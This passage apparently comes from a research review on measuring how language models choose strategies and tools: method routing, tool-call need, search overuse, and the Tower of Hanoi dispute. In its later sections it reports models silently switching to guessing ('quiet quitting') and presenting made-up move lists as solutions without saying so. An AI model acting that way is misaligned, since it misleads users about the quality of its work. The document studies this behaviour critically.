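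These runs all impose a style, so they can't show how well a model chooses one. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick a style for each problem, giving it reasons for the right picks. The model learned to pick short notes almost regardless of the problem and did little better than with a single fixed style.

### Choosing a method for each task

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full choice/no-choice study. It tested four models, all fairly old by now, on 761 tasks from ten benchmarks with six imposed methods: a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning, alternating between reasoning and tool calls (ReAct), planning before acting, criticising and revising an answer, and solving the task through code.

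The tasks were the same for every method, but only the last four methods had web search and code execution. On GAIA, a set of questions that often require searching the web, GPT-5 scored 28% with the plain prompt and 72% with ReAct. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the search engine and how much from the method. Zhou and colleagues accept this because people normally use ReAct with tools. The plain prompt also didn't force direct answers, since a reasoning model could still work through the problem internally.

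The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a method before each task. In one, the model read the task and named a method. In the other, a *router*, a small program trained on 532 of the tasks, predicted the best method from the task's text and simple features such as its length. The table shows accuracy on the other 229 tasks. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the six methods succeeded.

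| Model | Best single method | Model chooses | Router chooses | Any method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 60.3% | 64.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.7% | 42.4% | 54.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.8% | 27.5% | 32.8% | 56.8% |
| Average | 50.3% | 46.7% | 53.1% | 68.9% |

Only Gemini did better with its own choices than with its best single method, and the difference was three tasks. The two Qwen models chose ReAct for 42% and 48% of tasks, including many that didn't need tools. GPT-5's score with its own choices is 67.1% in the paper's text but 60.3% in the results table. Only the lower figure fits the paper's statement that every model's own choices did worse than the router.

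This test also differs from a free run, because a model that names a method in advance is predicting which method it will use, and it might choose differently if it started solving the task directly.

The router beat the best single method by 2.8 points on average, or about six tasks per model. That is 15% of the apparent gap between the best single method and the last column. Zhou and colleagues report 26% because they measure the gap from the plain prompt. The table shows the best of the five router versions they tried, though all five beat the best single method on average.

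The figures in the last column are probably too high, because each task had six chances to be solved. Zhou and colleagues argue that the variation isn't noise, since different methods solved different tasks. Even for the two methods with the most similar results, both solved only 61% of the tasks that at least one solved. But two runs of the same method can also differ. If a method had a 50% chance of solving each task, two runs would both solve only a third of the tasks that at least one solved.

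The models ran at temperature zero, so repeated runs are less likely to differ, but a small change in wording could still turn a right answer into a wrong one. Running each method several times with reworded prompts would show how much two runs of the same method normally overlap.

### Comparing responses to the same question

Researchers can also reduce the selection effect without forcing the model to use a particular strategy, by comparing free responses to the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* to study the length of reasoning traces and the share of each trace spent reviewing earlier steps. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 mathematics and 198 science questions.

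For each question, they subtracted the average trace length from the length of each trace. They did the same with correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then correlated the two sets of differences. Each trace is compared only with others on the same question, so a hard question that leads to long traces and wrong answers doesn't make long traces look bad.

Shorter traces were more often right for most models on both sets of questions. Most models were also right more often when they reviewed less, but in mathematics Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right more often when it reviewed more. These results apply only to questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, because the others provide no comparison. For every model except Claude, the 16 traces for each question were sampled at four different temperatures, so sampling conditions varied even within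 a question.

A larger problem is that events within a run can affect both length and accuracy. A model that makes an early mistake may write more, review more and still fail, even if the extra writing does no harm. A comparison of direct and stepwise responses to one problem would have the same flaw if the model tends to write out steps when its first idea doesn't work.

Feng and colleagues therefore looked for causal evidence. They measured the share of steps in each trace that belonged to abandoned attempts. This share predicted wrong answers more consistently than length or reviewing did. On a set of 30 competition problems, picking the trace with the smallest share out of 64 raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 points compared with picking at random. They call this causal evidence, but it shows only that the measure predicts success. The selection would work just as well if abandoned attempts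 were only a sign that the model was struggling and did not themselves cause wrong answers.

Their editing experiment is a better test. They took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut each one off just after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue with that attempt either left in or removed. When they removed the last abandoned attempt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b's from 16.5% to 27.3%. Leaving the attempt in therefore lowered accuracy, at least in traces that had led to wrong answers. Repeating the experiment on traces that led to right answers would show whether some abandoned attempts help.

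## Calling a tool or answering unaided

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and let them search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. GPT may have skipped necessary searches, Claude may have made unnecessary ones, or both. We can't tell from these rates, because they don't show which prompts each model could have answered unaided.

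A more useful count sorts every problem by need as well as by use:

| | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model needs the tool | Useful call | Missed call |
| Model doesn't need the tool | Needless call | Sound unaided answer |

Both rows matter because a model can avoid every needless call by almost never calling a tool. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a small model that did this, calling a tool on only 1 of 238 prompts.

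### Code against text in older models

A stronger model can score worse than a weaker one if it fails to call a tool when it needs one. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models that could either answer in text or write and run code. On multiplication, GPT-4o answered short problems correctly in text and very long ones correctly with code. It made errors on problems of intermediate length, which it still answered in text even though they were too long for it to solve that way. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the problems became slightly harder, and got all of them right. Chen and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's errors to overconfidence.

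More code doesn't always help, though. In the Game of 24, where the solver combines given numbers to make 24, telling the models to use code worked no better than telling them to use text, and sometimes worked worse. When told to use code, they often wrote programs that tried a few guesses instead of searching all the combinations. A log would record these as code runs, although the method was much the same as in a text answer.

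### Need measured by ten runs

Multiplication has an obvious scale of difficulty, but most tasks don't, and a problem that one model needs a calculator for may be easy for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore defined need separately for each model. They ran the model ten times on each problem without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted the model as needing a tool for that problem. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

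They tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 factual questions of a test called TruthfulQA. These are the arithmetic results, as shares of all problems:

| Model | Useful call | Missed call | Needless call | Sound unaided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
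| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

The models either missed a needed call or made a needless one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly needless calculator calls, while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly missed ones. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't, which is slightly worse than calling at random.

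These tendencies don't always carry over to another domain. Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly needless calls in arithmetic, but on the factual questions it had more missed calls (17.9%) than needless ones (13.2%). Qwen3-4B shifted in the opposite direction, from mostly missed calls in arithmetic to mostly needless ones on the factual questions. Only the two Llama models had more missed calls than needless ones in both domains.

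The combined mismatch rate is a poor summary because it treats the two errors as equally bad. In seven of the eight combinations of model and domain, never calling a tool would have produced a lower rate than the model's actual choices did. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, it would have cut the rate from 41.7% to 14.5%, even though all the remaining mismatches would be on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

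### Need as a matter of degree

The ten-run rule is strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets through ten runs without an error only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the rule labels 40% of such problems as needing a tool. Adding runs raises the share: on average, 26.2% of arithmetic problems were labeled this way with 5 runs, 32.0% with 10 and 34.7% with 15, and with enough runs almost any problem would be. Cheng and colleagues intend this, because they want to know whether a model can solve a problem reliably. That is reasonable, but the number of runs then partly determines how many calls count as missed.

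The strictness makes some of the figures more trustworthy than others. The figure for Qwen3-8B's needless calls is fairly trustworthy, because the model had solved each of those problems ten times out of ten. But many of Llama-3.2-3B's missed calls were probably on problems that it nearly always gets right. It would help to know how many of its unaided answers to the missed-call problems were wrong.

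An alternative is to ask whether a call is worth its cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, set out the condition, which in simplified form is

p_tool − p_unaided > c / v,

where the left side is the gain in the chance of a right answer, c is the extra cost of the call and v is the value of a right answer. If a calculator raises the chance from 95% to 99.9% and a right answer is worth a dollar, the call is worthwhile at any price below 4.9 cents. Under the ten-run rule, the same call has a 60% chance of counting as needless.

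### The price of a needless call

A calculator on the same machine uses almost no compute, so Qwen3-8B's needless calls did little harm unless they caused errors or delays. Web search uses more resources. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures this use in tokens. It counts each response's output tokens, a quarter of its input tokens and 500 tokens for each search, then divides the total for all responses by the number of correct ones. Across nine models, search doubled the result, from 382 to 765 tokens per correct response. Search also raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, so much of the extra use was worthwhile. But on unanswerable questions, where the correct response is to decline, the models declined less often with search (47.7%) than without it (54.7%).

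A needless call can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted what tools returned. In one test, a code tool returned numbers that were too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and half of them also had the sign reversed. The model gpt-oss-120b passed on the wrong number for 59.2% of the arithmetic problems it could solve unaided. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 passed on false search results for 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. The everyday risk depends on how often real tools are wrong. If searches return false results 2% of the time and the model accepts 40% of them, needless searches lower its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

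A test of task success will miss an unnecessary tool call that only adds a step. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, had a DeepSeek model open a simulated door with one of several keys. The prompt stated which key worked, and an optional inspection could only repeat that information. The model inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions, and in at least three of them it had already named the right key. It never inspected first when an unrelated exchange about penguins came before the task. The door opened every time. In a small follow-up where two keys worked, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the menu listed inspection first, and in 1 of 12 when it listed opening first.

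An available tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, first without a tool and then with a related tool that was no use for answering. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped the most, from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. The four-cell table of need against use would count that reply as a sound unaided answer. Grok 4.1 Fast, by contrast, answered every question correctly with the tool available.

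### Sorting problems with the runs that score them

Zeng and colleagues compared tool use on easy and hard problems. They tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, have since been superseded. Each model first answered every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least half of its answers were right, and as complex otherwise. The models then tried the same problems with the option of running Python code.

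| Models | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without and with the tool | Accuracy on complex problems, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2%, 86.4% | 16.4%, 46.0% |
| Four models trained to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2%, 89.9% | 18.3%, 29.1% |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8%, 81.3% | 14.1%, 15.6% |

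The models called the tool almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones. The same eight runs without tools were used both to sort the problems into simple and complex and to measure accuracy without tools. This is a flaw in the accuracy comparison, in which tools seem to hurt on simple problems and help on complex ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance on every problem and the tool makes no difference. By luck, it will get at least four of eight answers right on some problems, and these will average 61% in the sorting runs, while the others will average 31%. In new runs both groups will score 50%, so the tool will seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on "simple" problems and raise it by 19 on "complex" ones. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a group chosen for its extreme scores to score closer to the average next time.

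Regression to the mean therefore explains part of both changes in the table, but not equally. It moves right answers from one group to the other without changing the expected total. GPT-5.2 gained 5.8 points on its 59 complex problems, or about 3.4 problems. If that whole gain came from regression, the matching loss across its 1,260 simple problems would be only 0.3 points, but the actual loss was 4.3. So regression may account for GPT-5.2's gain on complex problems but for very little of its loss on simple ones. Gemini 3's gain of 51 points on complex problems is far too big to be explained by regression.

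Combining the two groups removes the problem. Zeng and colleagues give group sizes for 15 of the models, and 13 of these did worse on the whole test when they had the tool, by 1 to 43 points. One exception, SimpleTIR-7B, was trained with a method that filters out useless tool turns. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from 36% to 70% with the tool. But 36% is hard to believe on grade-school problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 77% of the time, so something probably went wrong in Claude's runs without the tool.

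In a separate analysis, Zeng and colleagues sorted problems by accuracy over 1,024 runs without tools. With that many runs, the standard error of a problem's score is at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 18 for eight runs, so regression to the mean hardly matters. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls per problem where it was right more than 90% of the time unaided, and the tool lowered its accuracy on problems where its unaided score was above about 80%. It made only 0.56 calls per simple problem in the first analysis, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way, but both results suggest overuse.

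### Rewarding only the right answer

One likely cause of overuse is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. This amounts to setting c to zero in the condition for a worthwhile call, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call.

When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Accuracy on those problems also rose a great deal, so the increase alone isn't evidence of overuse. A second reward, which deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct response, provides better evidence. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 calls per problem across three tests instead of 5.1, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. On GSM8K, its calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem with no loss of accuracy, so most of them had been unnecessary.

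Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always have this effect on easy problems. After such training, the 32-billion-parameter version made half as many tool calls on GSM8K as before.

### From recognising need to making a call

A model might choose wrongly between calling a tool and answering unaided because it can't tell whether it needs the tool, or because it can tell but doesn't act on it. Zeng and colleagues favour the first explanation, and Cheng and colleagues favour the second.

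Cheng and colleagues trained one *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they then compared the actual need, the first probe's prediction and the model's action on each problem. In most mismatches, the first probe had identified the need correctly, but the model had done the opposite of what was needed. This happened even when the probe's confidence was very high. Just before the model began to write, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity.

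"Recognising" may be too strong a word for what the first probe found. The probe had an advantage over the model because the researchers trained it on the need labels, while nobody had trained the model to match them. It may also have picked up something as simple as the length of a sum, which predicts errors even if the model has no estimate of its own ability. Consistent with this, need was harder to predict for factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording. The researchers could reverse the model's decision to call in most cases by shifting its internal activity along the second probe's direction. They had no comparable test for the first probe and describe that result as correlational.

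The information is useful in any case. When Cheng and colleagues used the first probe to force or block calls on new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Instructions are less selective. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that asking models to use tools sparingly also suppressed calls they needed. For one Qwen model, each call avoided on hard tasks reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as each call avoided on easy ones. A probe-based method cut calls by 38% across six models and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

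What models write also provides evidence of the gap. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that kept returning nothing helpful. The agents described its results as useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped querying it for that reason.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool is unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need one for any of the factual questions, although it had failed 28% of them in at least one of ten runs. Being asked also changed whether models called a tool on 18% to 49% of problems.

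### Newer commercial models

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the choice/no-choice method to test GPT-5.5 and six open models. Each model described people, places and other entities with search forbidden, required or optional. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search. When search was optional, it searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85, so the searches it chose to make brought no measurable benefit.

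Picking the better of the two imposed runs for each entity would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of entities. This suggests that GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong entities. However, the 0.94 is too high because some of the better runs were better by luck, as explained in the previous section. Never searching and always searching differed by only 0.01, so GPT-5.5 may have had little to gain from choosing well.

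Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had searched, with search switched off. A language-model judge rated factual accuracy out of 5. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's score fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, although Claude's answers became a little less complete. So GPT's few searches were mostly useful, but many of Claude's probably weren't.

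That doesn't show that GPT searched enough. Its answers to the 860 prompts where it didn't search scored higher, at 3.97, and Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at judging when they can do without search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether a search would have improved the answers.

Some of the variation in call rates comes from the instructions that companies give their models. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat searched on, so the model also affects the call rate.

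*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) used 200 questions about news from after the models' training and 200 about common knowledge, which avoided having to estimate when a model needed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the common-knowledge questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. On 90 of the 152 where it didn't search, it said that it lacked the information, even though it had a search tool. But its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini never received those instructions because of a coding error.

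Even the good results partly reflect how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model on the news questions from −1 to 1, adding points for searching and then answering correctly and subtracting points for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest.

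## Changes of strategy as problems get harder

Chen and colleagues discovered GPT-4o's switch from text to code on multiplication only because they varied the length of the numbers. To find such changes, researchers choose a task they can gradually make harder, run the model many times at each level, and plot each strategy's share against difficulty. They compare these curves with those for accuracy and the number of tokens the model writes.

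Accuracy can collapse while a model's strategy stays the same, so the accuracy curve alone can't show whether the strategy changed. The Tower of Hanoi, used in the earlier experiments on how models check their moves, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Suppose a model always follows a correct method and gets each move right 99% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, and a gradual one as a sign of real algorithmic reasoning. But under the formula behind these percentages, which the paper also gives, accuracy falls abruptly even for a model that follows the algorithm throughout.

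Token counts can also help detect a change of strategy. If problems require more work but the model writes less, it is probably no longer doing all of the work in writing. Finding out what it does instead requires reading the responses.

### Deciding whether a grammar generates a string

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, plotted all three curves for a task about formal grammars. A grammar of this kind is a list of rules for rewriting symbols. Here is an invented one with four rules:

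- S → A B
- A → A A
- A → x
- B → y

Starting from S, these rules generate xy, xxy, xxxy and so on, but never yx. In the test, a model gets a grammar and a string and must decide whether the grammar generates the string. A sound method either finds a *derivation*, a series of rule applications that leads from S to the string, or shows that none exists. With standard algorithms, the work grows with the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

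The researchers randomly generated 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 symbols. For each grammar and length, they aimed for ten strings that the grammar generates and ten that it doesn't. In spring 2025, the best of eight models, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It was followed by gpt-4.1-mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%, while three small open models scored just under 50%. Accuracy dropped fastest at string lengths between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. On the largest grammars, every model scored at or below chance.

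The three gpt-4.1 models show their working, so Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort their responses. A response counted as *rule-based* if it gave a full derivation or rigorously ruled one out, and as *heuristic* if it argued from features such as the string's length. Another category covered writing code. In all three models, the rule-based share peaked at very short strings and then fell quickly as heuristics took over. The number of tokens peaked at around the same string lengths and then declined. Even at that peak, the models used only about a tenth of the token limit, so they had plenty of room to continue.

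The models' answers also look like guesses. At 50 symbols, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini answered yes to nearly every string, while gpt-4.1 answered no to most strings at every length.

The researchers checked the judge by labelling 62 responses themselves, balanced across short, medium and long strings. GPT-5 agreed with their majority label on 83% and o4-mini on 68%, so they used GPT-5. The sample is small, and choosing the judge on the same responses slightly overstates its agreement with them. Errors at this rate would blur the curve, but they could create a steep fall only if the judge's mistakes changed with length. With about 20 responses in each length band, the check could detect only a large change. Petty and colleagues also warn that the labels may be too generous, because a response can count as rule-based even if it contains mistakes.

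The judge could label a response "rule-based" only if it reached its conclusion without guesswork. A model that works through much of a derivation, gets stuck and guesses therefore gets the same label as one that guesses immediately from the string's length. So the curve shows where models stop finishing the sound method, but many of them may still start it. A separate label for abandoned derivations would show whether longer strings change which method models try first or only make them more likely to abandon a derivation.

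The proportion of strings for which the right answer is "no" also varies with length, because some grammars can't produce ten strings of every length. Ruling out every derivation is usually harder than finding one, so the changing proportion could account for part of the shift unless the researchers plot the "yes" and "no" strings separately.

### Inferring a switch from token counts

OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning traces of o3 and o4-mini, so no judge could sort them. But the token counts in the providers' records also peaked early and then declined as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues conclude that both models must have been "quiet quitting", silently switching from a sound method to guessing.

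Part of this inference is solid. In grammars of this form, deriving a string of ℓ symbols takes 2ℓ − 1 rule applications, or 99 for 50 symbols. At ten tokens per application, writing out those 99 steps takes about 1,000 tokens, not counting false starts, so a shorter trace can't contain the full derivation.

This minimum applies only to strings that the grammar generates. In the invented grammar, anyone can immediately reject a string that ends in x, however long it is. An average that also includes strings the grammar doesn't generate can therefore fall for legitimate reasons.

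Even when a trace is too short, we can't tell from it what the model did. Both models were more accurate on strings that the grammar doesn't generate. This would happen if they guessed "no" on hard problems, but also if they searched for a derivation, gave up early and answered "no" because they hadn't found one. The second method is unreliable, but it isn't a guess from surface features. Because their curves resemble those of gpt-4.1, o3 and o4-mini probably change strategy too, but the resemblance doesn't show which strategy they switch to. If the model had to give a derivation with every "yes", a program could check it, though asking for one might change how the model works.

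### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute in 2025 concerned a similar drop in tokens. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles at increasing sizes, including the Tower of Hanoi, and asked the models for the complete list of moves. A simulator then ran the moves and passed the list only if every move was legal and the disks ended up on the right peg.

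Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Most stayed far below their token limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that such models' reasoning may have a fundamental limit.

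Critics objected mainly that the simulator failed a list that stopped early just as it failed an illegal move, whatever the reason for stopping. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) cites a response from someone else's replication in which the model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Chan (2025) reran the puzzle for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the requested format without working it out. That would explain the shorter traces. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributes the collapse to the experimental set-up.

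Lawsen also changed the format by asking four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could have worked through all 32,767 moves themselves, which is closer to what the Apple team had tested.

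Both sides had to correct their arguments. Lawsen first assumed that models solving the Tower of Hanoi had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. But the models usually wrote the list once, at about ten tokens per move. Twelve disks then take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine. Lawsen now argues that models stop because they misjudge how many tokens they have.

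Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, some of which needed longer answers than any model could output. They also dropped the largest versions of a second puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat. Their paper had said the boat held three people, but under the puzzle's rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. A model that correctly pointed this out would have been marked wrong. Chan later accepted that the researchers might have used a bigger boat for those cases, but their models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

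The Apple team's best reply is that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before length could be a problem. This rules out truncation as the main cause, but not the behaviour Chan observed, because a list written without working is also likely to go wrong early. However, Chan observed this behaviour from nine disks upwards, so the collapse in Claude's accuracy at eight needs another explanation.

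Random guessing would also be very unlikely to produce forty legal moves in a row, since at most half of the possible moves between pegs are legal in any position. The model must have been following some pattern, but it may not have been calculating the moves. The first 31 moves of the eight-disk solution are a five-disk solution, except for which peg the disks end up on, and the model may have memorized that sequence.

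Finally, the researchers filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format. They report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. No whole number of correct responses out of 25 gives that percentage, but 4 out of 22 does. So the scores were probably based on different numbers of responses, and the filter may have removed some of the responses that the critics considered most important.

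### Coding an answer that isn't there

A coder could have settled much of this by recording why each list was wrong or missing. After a simulator has set aside the correct lists, four checks sort the rest:

1. Did the software report that the response hit its token limit? If so, the label is *truncated*.
2. Does the response give a program in place of the list? The coder runs it, and if it prints a valid solution, the label is *correct program*. If it doesn't, the label is *wrong execution*.
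3. Does the reply admit that it leaves out moves or that the model hasn't worked them out? If so, the label is *announced stopping*.
4. Does the trace or the list show the model applying a recognisable method until it slips? If so, the label is *wrong execution*. If the model presents a list with no such method behind it, the label is *unannounced guess*.

The third check should use only the reply, because a remark in a hidden trace does not warn the user. Claude's responses in Chan's test would count as announced stopping if the remark was in the reply, but the coder should also record that they included a wrong list, because the warning would not help someone who copied that list into a program.

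The fourth check is the hardest. A model can work out Tower of Hanoi moves while writing the list, so a short trace doesn't prove that it guessed. The coder can compare the list with the standard solution and see whether a single mistake spoils an otherwise sensible sequence, but a memorised opening will look the same as a calculated one. If the trace is hidden and the list is ambiguous, the accurate label is "wrong list, cause unknown".

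Here are 100 invented responses to a ten-disk puzzle:

| Label | Responses | Pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 12 | Pass |
| Wrong execution | 24 | Fail |
| Truncated | 4 | Fail |
| Announced stopping | 20 | Fail |
| Correct program | 24 | Fail |
| Unannounced guess | 16 | Fail |

The pass rate is 12%, although 36% of the responses contain a working solution. If a format filter first removes the 24 programs because they contain no list, the pass rate rises to 12 out of 76, or 16%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A second model that got 12 lists right and made up the other 88 would also have a 12% pass rate, but its users would have much more reason to worry.

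The labels also help in choosing a remedy. A higher token limit might fix the 4 truncated responses, and explicitly asking for the full list might change some of the 20 that stopped. Neither would prevent the 24 execution errors. Execution errors should become more common as disks are added and the number of moves grows, while announced stopping may jump at the number of disks where the list starts to look too long.

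### Asking for fewer moves at a time

If models fail at the Tower of Hanoi only because the list of moves is long, they should do better when they can give it in pieces. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but moved disks back and forth without solving the puzzle.

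The same model solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, so length alone clearly didn't cause its failures. It performed worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote the whole list of moves at once, and the models got caught in loops. With eight disks, when the models returned to an earlier position, they repeated their previous move from it about 40% of the time. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

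These results suggest that deliberate stopping doesn't explain everything. But they don't show why the original lists failed, because the new format may have changed the strategy. A model that writes the whole solution can recite a familiar sequence from the start, while one that resumes from the middle has to work out where it is in the solution, which could be harder.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) removed that difficulty by putting the solution strategy in the prompt and asking for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any single move. That is still too high for a long solution, since even one error per thousand moves leaves less than a 2% chance of completing the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require without a mistake. But when errors are rare at every step, sampling several answers for each move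 and keeping the most common one removes most of them. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a similar system to complete a million-step Hanoi solution without an error.

Pushkin and Abbé also distinguished two faults that the label "wrong execution" covers. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly erred by choosing the wrong move. In another of the Apple puzzles, where two rows of coloured checkers swap sides, it usually chose a correct move but then miscopied the board, for example by dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones. At a few positions it miscopied the board more than half the time, so voting over repeated answers could not correct the mistake. Having the model plan eight moves ahead and combining the overlapping plans raised its success with 12 checkers on each side from 16% to 56%.

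### What newer models do

The models in the original dispute are now old, and the fall in tokens no longer looks like a general feature of reasoning models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on block-stacking problems and that its reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the steps required. The paper concludes from token counts and summaries of the model's hidden traces that the model searches through the blocks systematically. Inferring a systematic search from rising token counts has a similar weakness to inferring "quiet quitting" from falling ones. Steady growth fits a step-by-step search, but it could also fit other methods that take more writing as the stacks grow.

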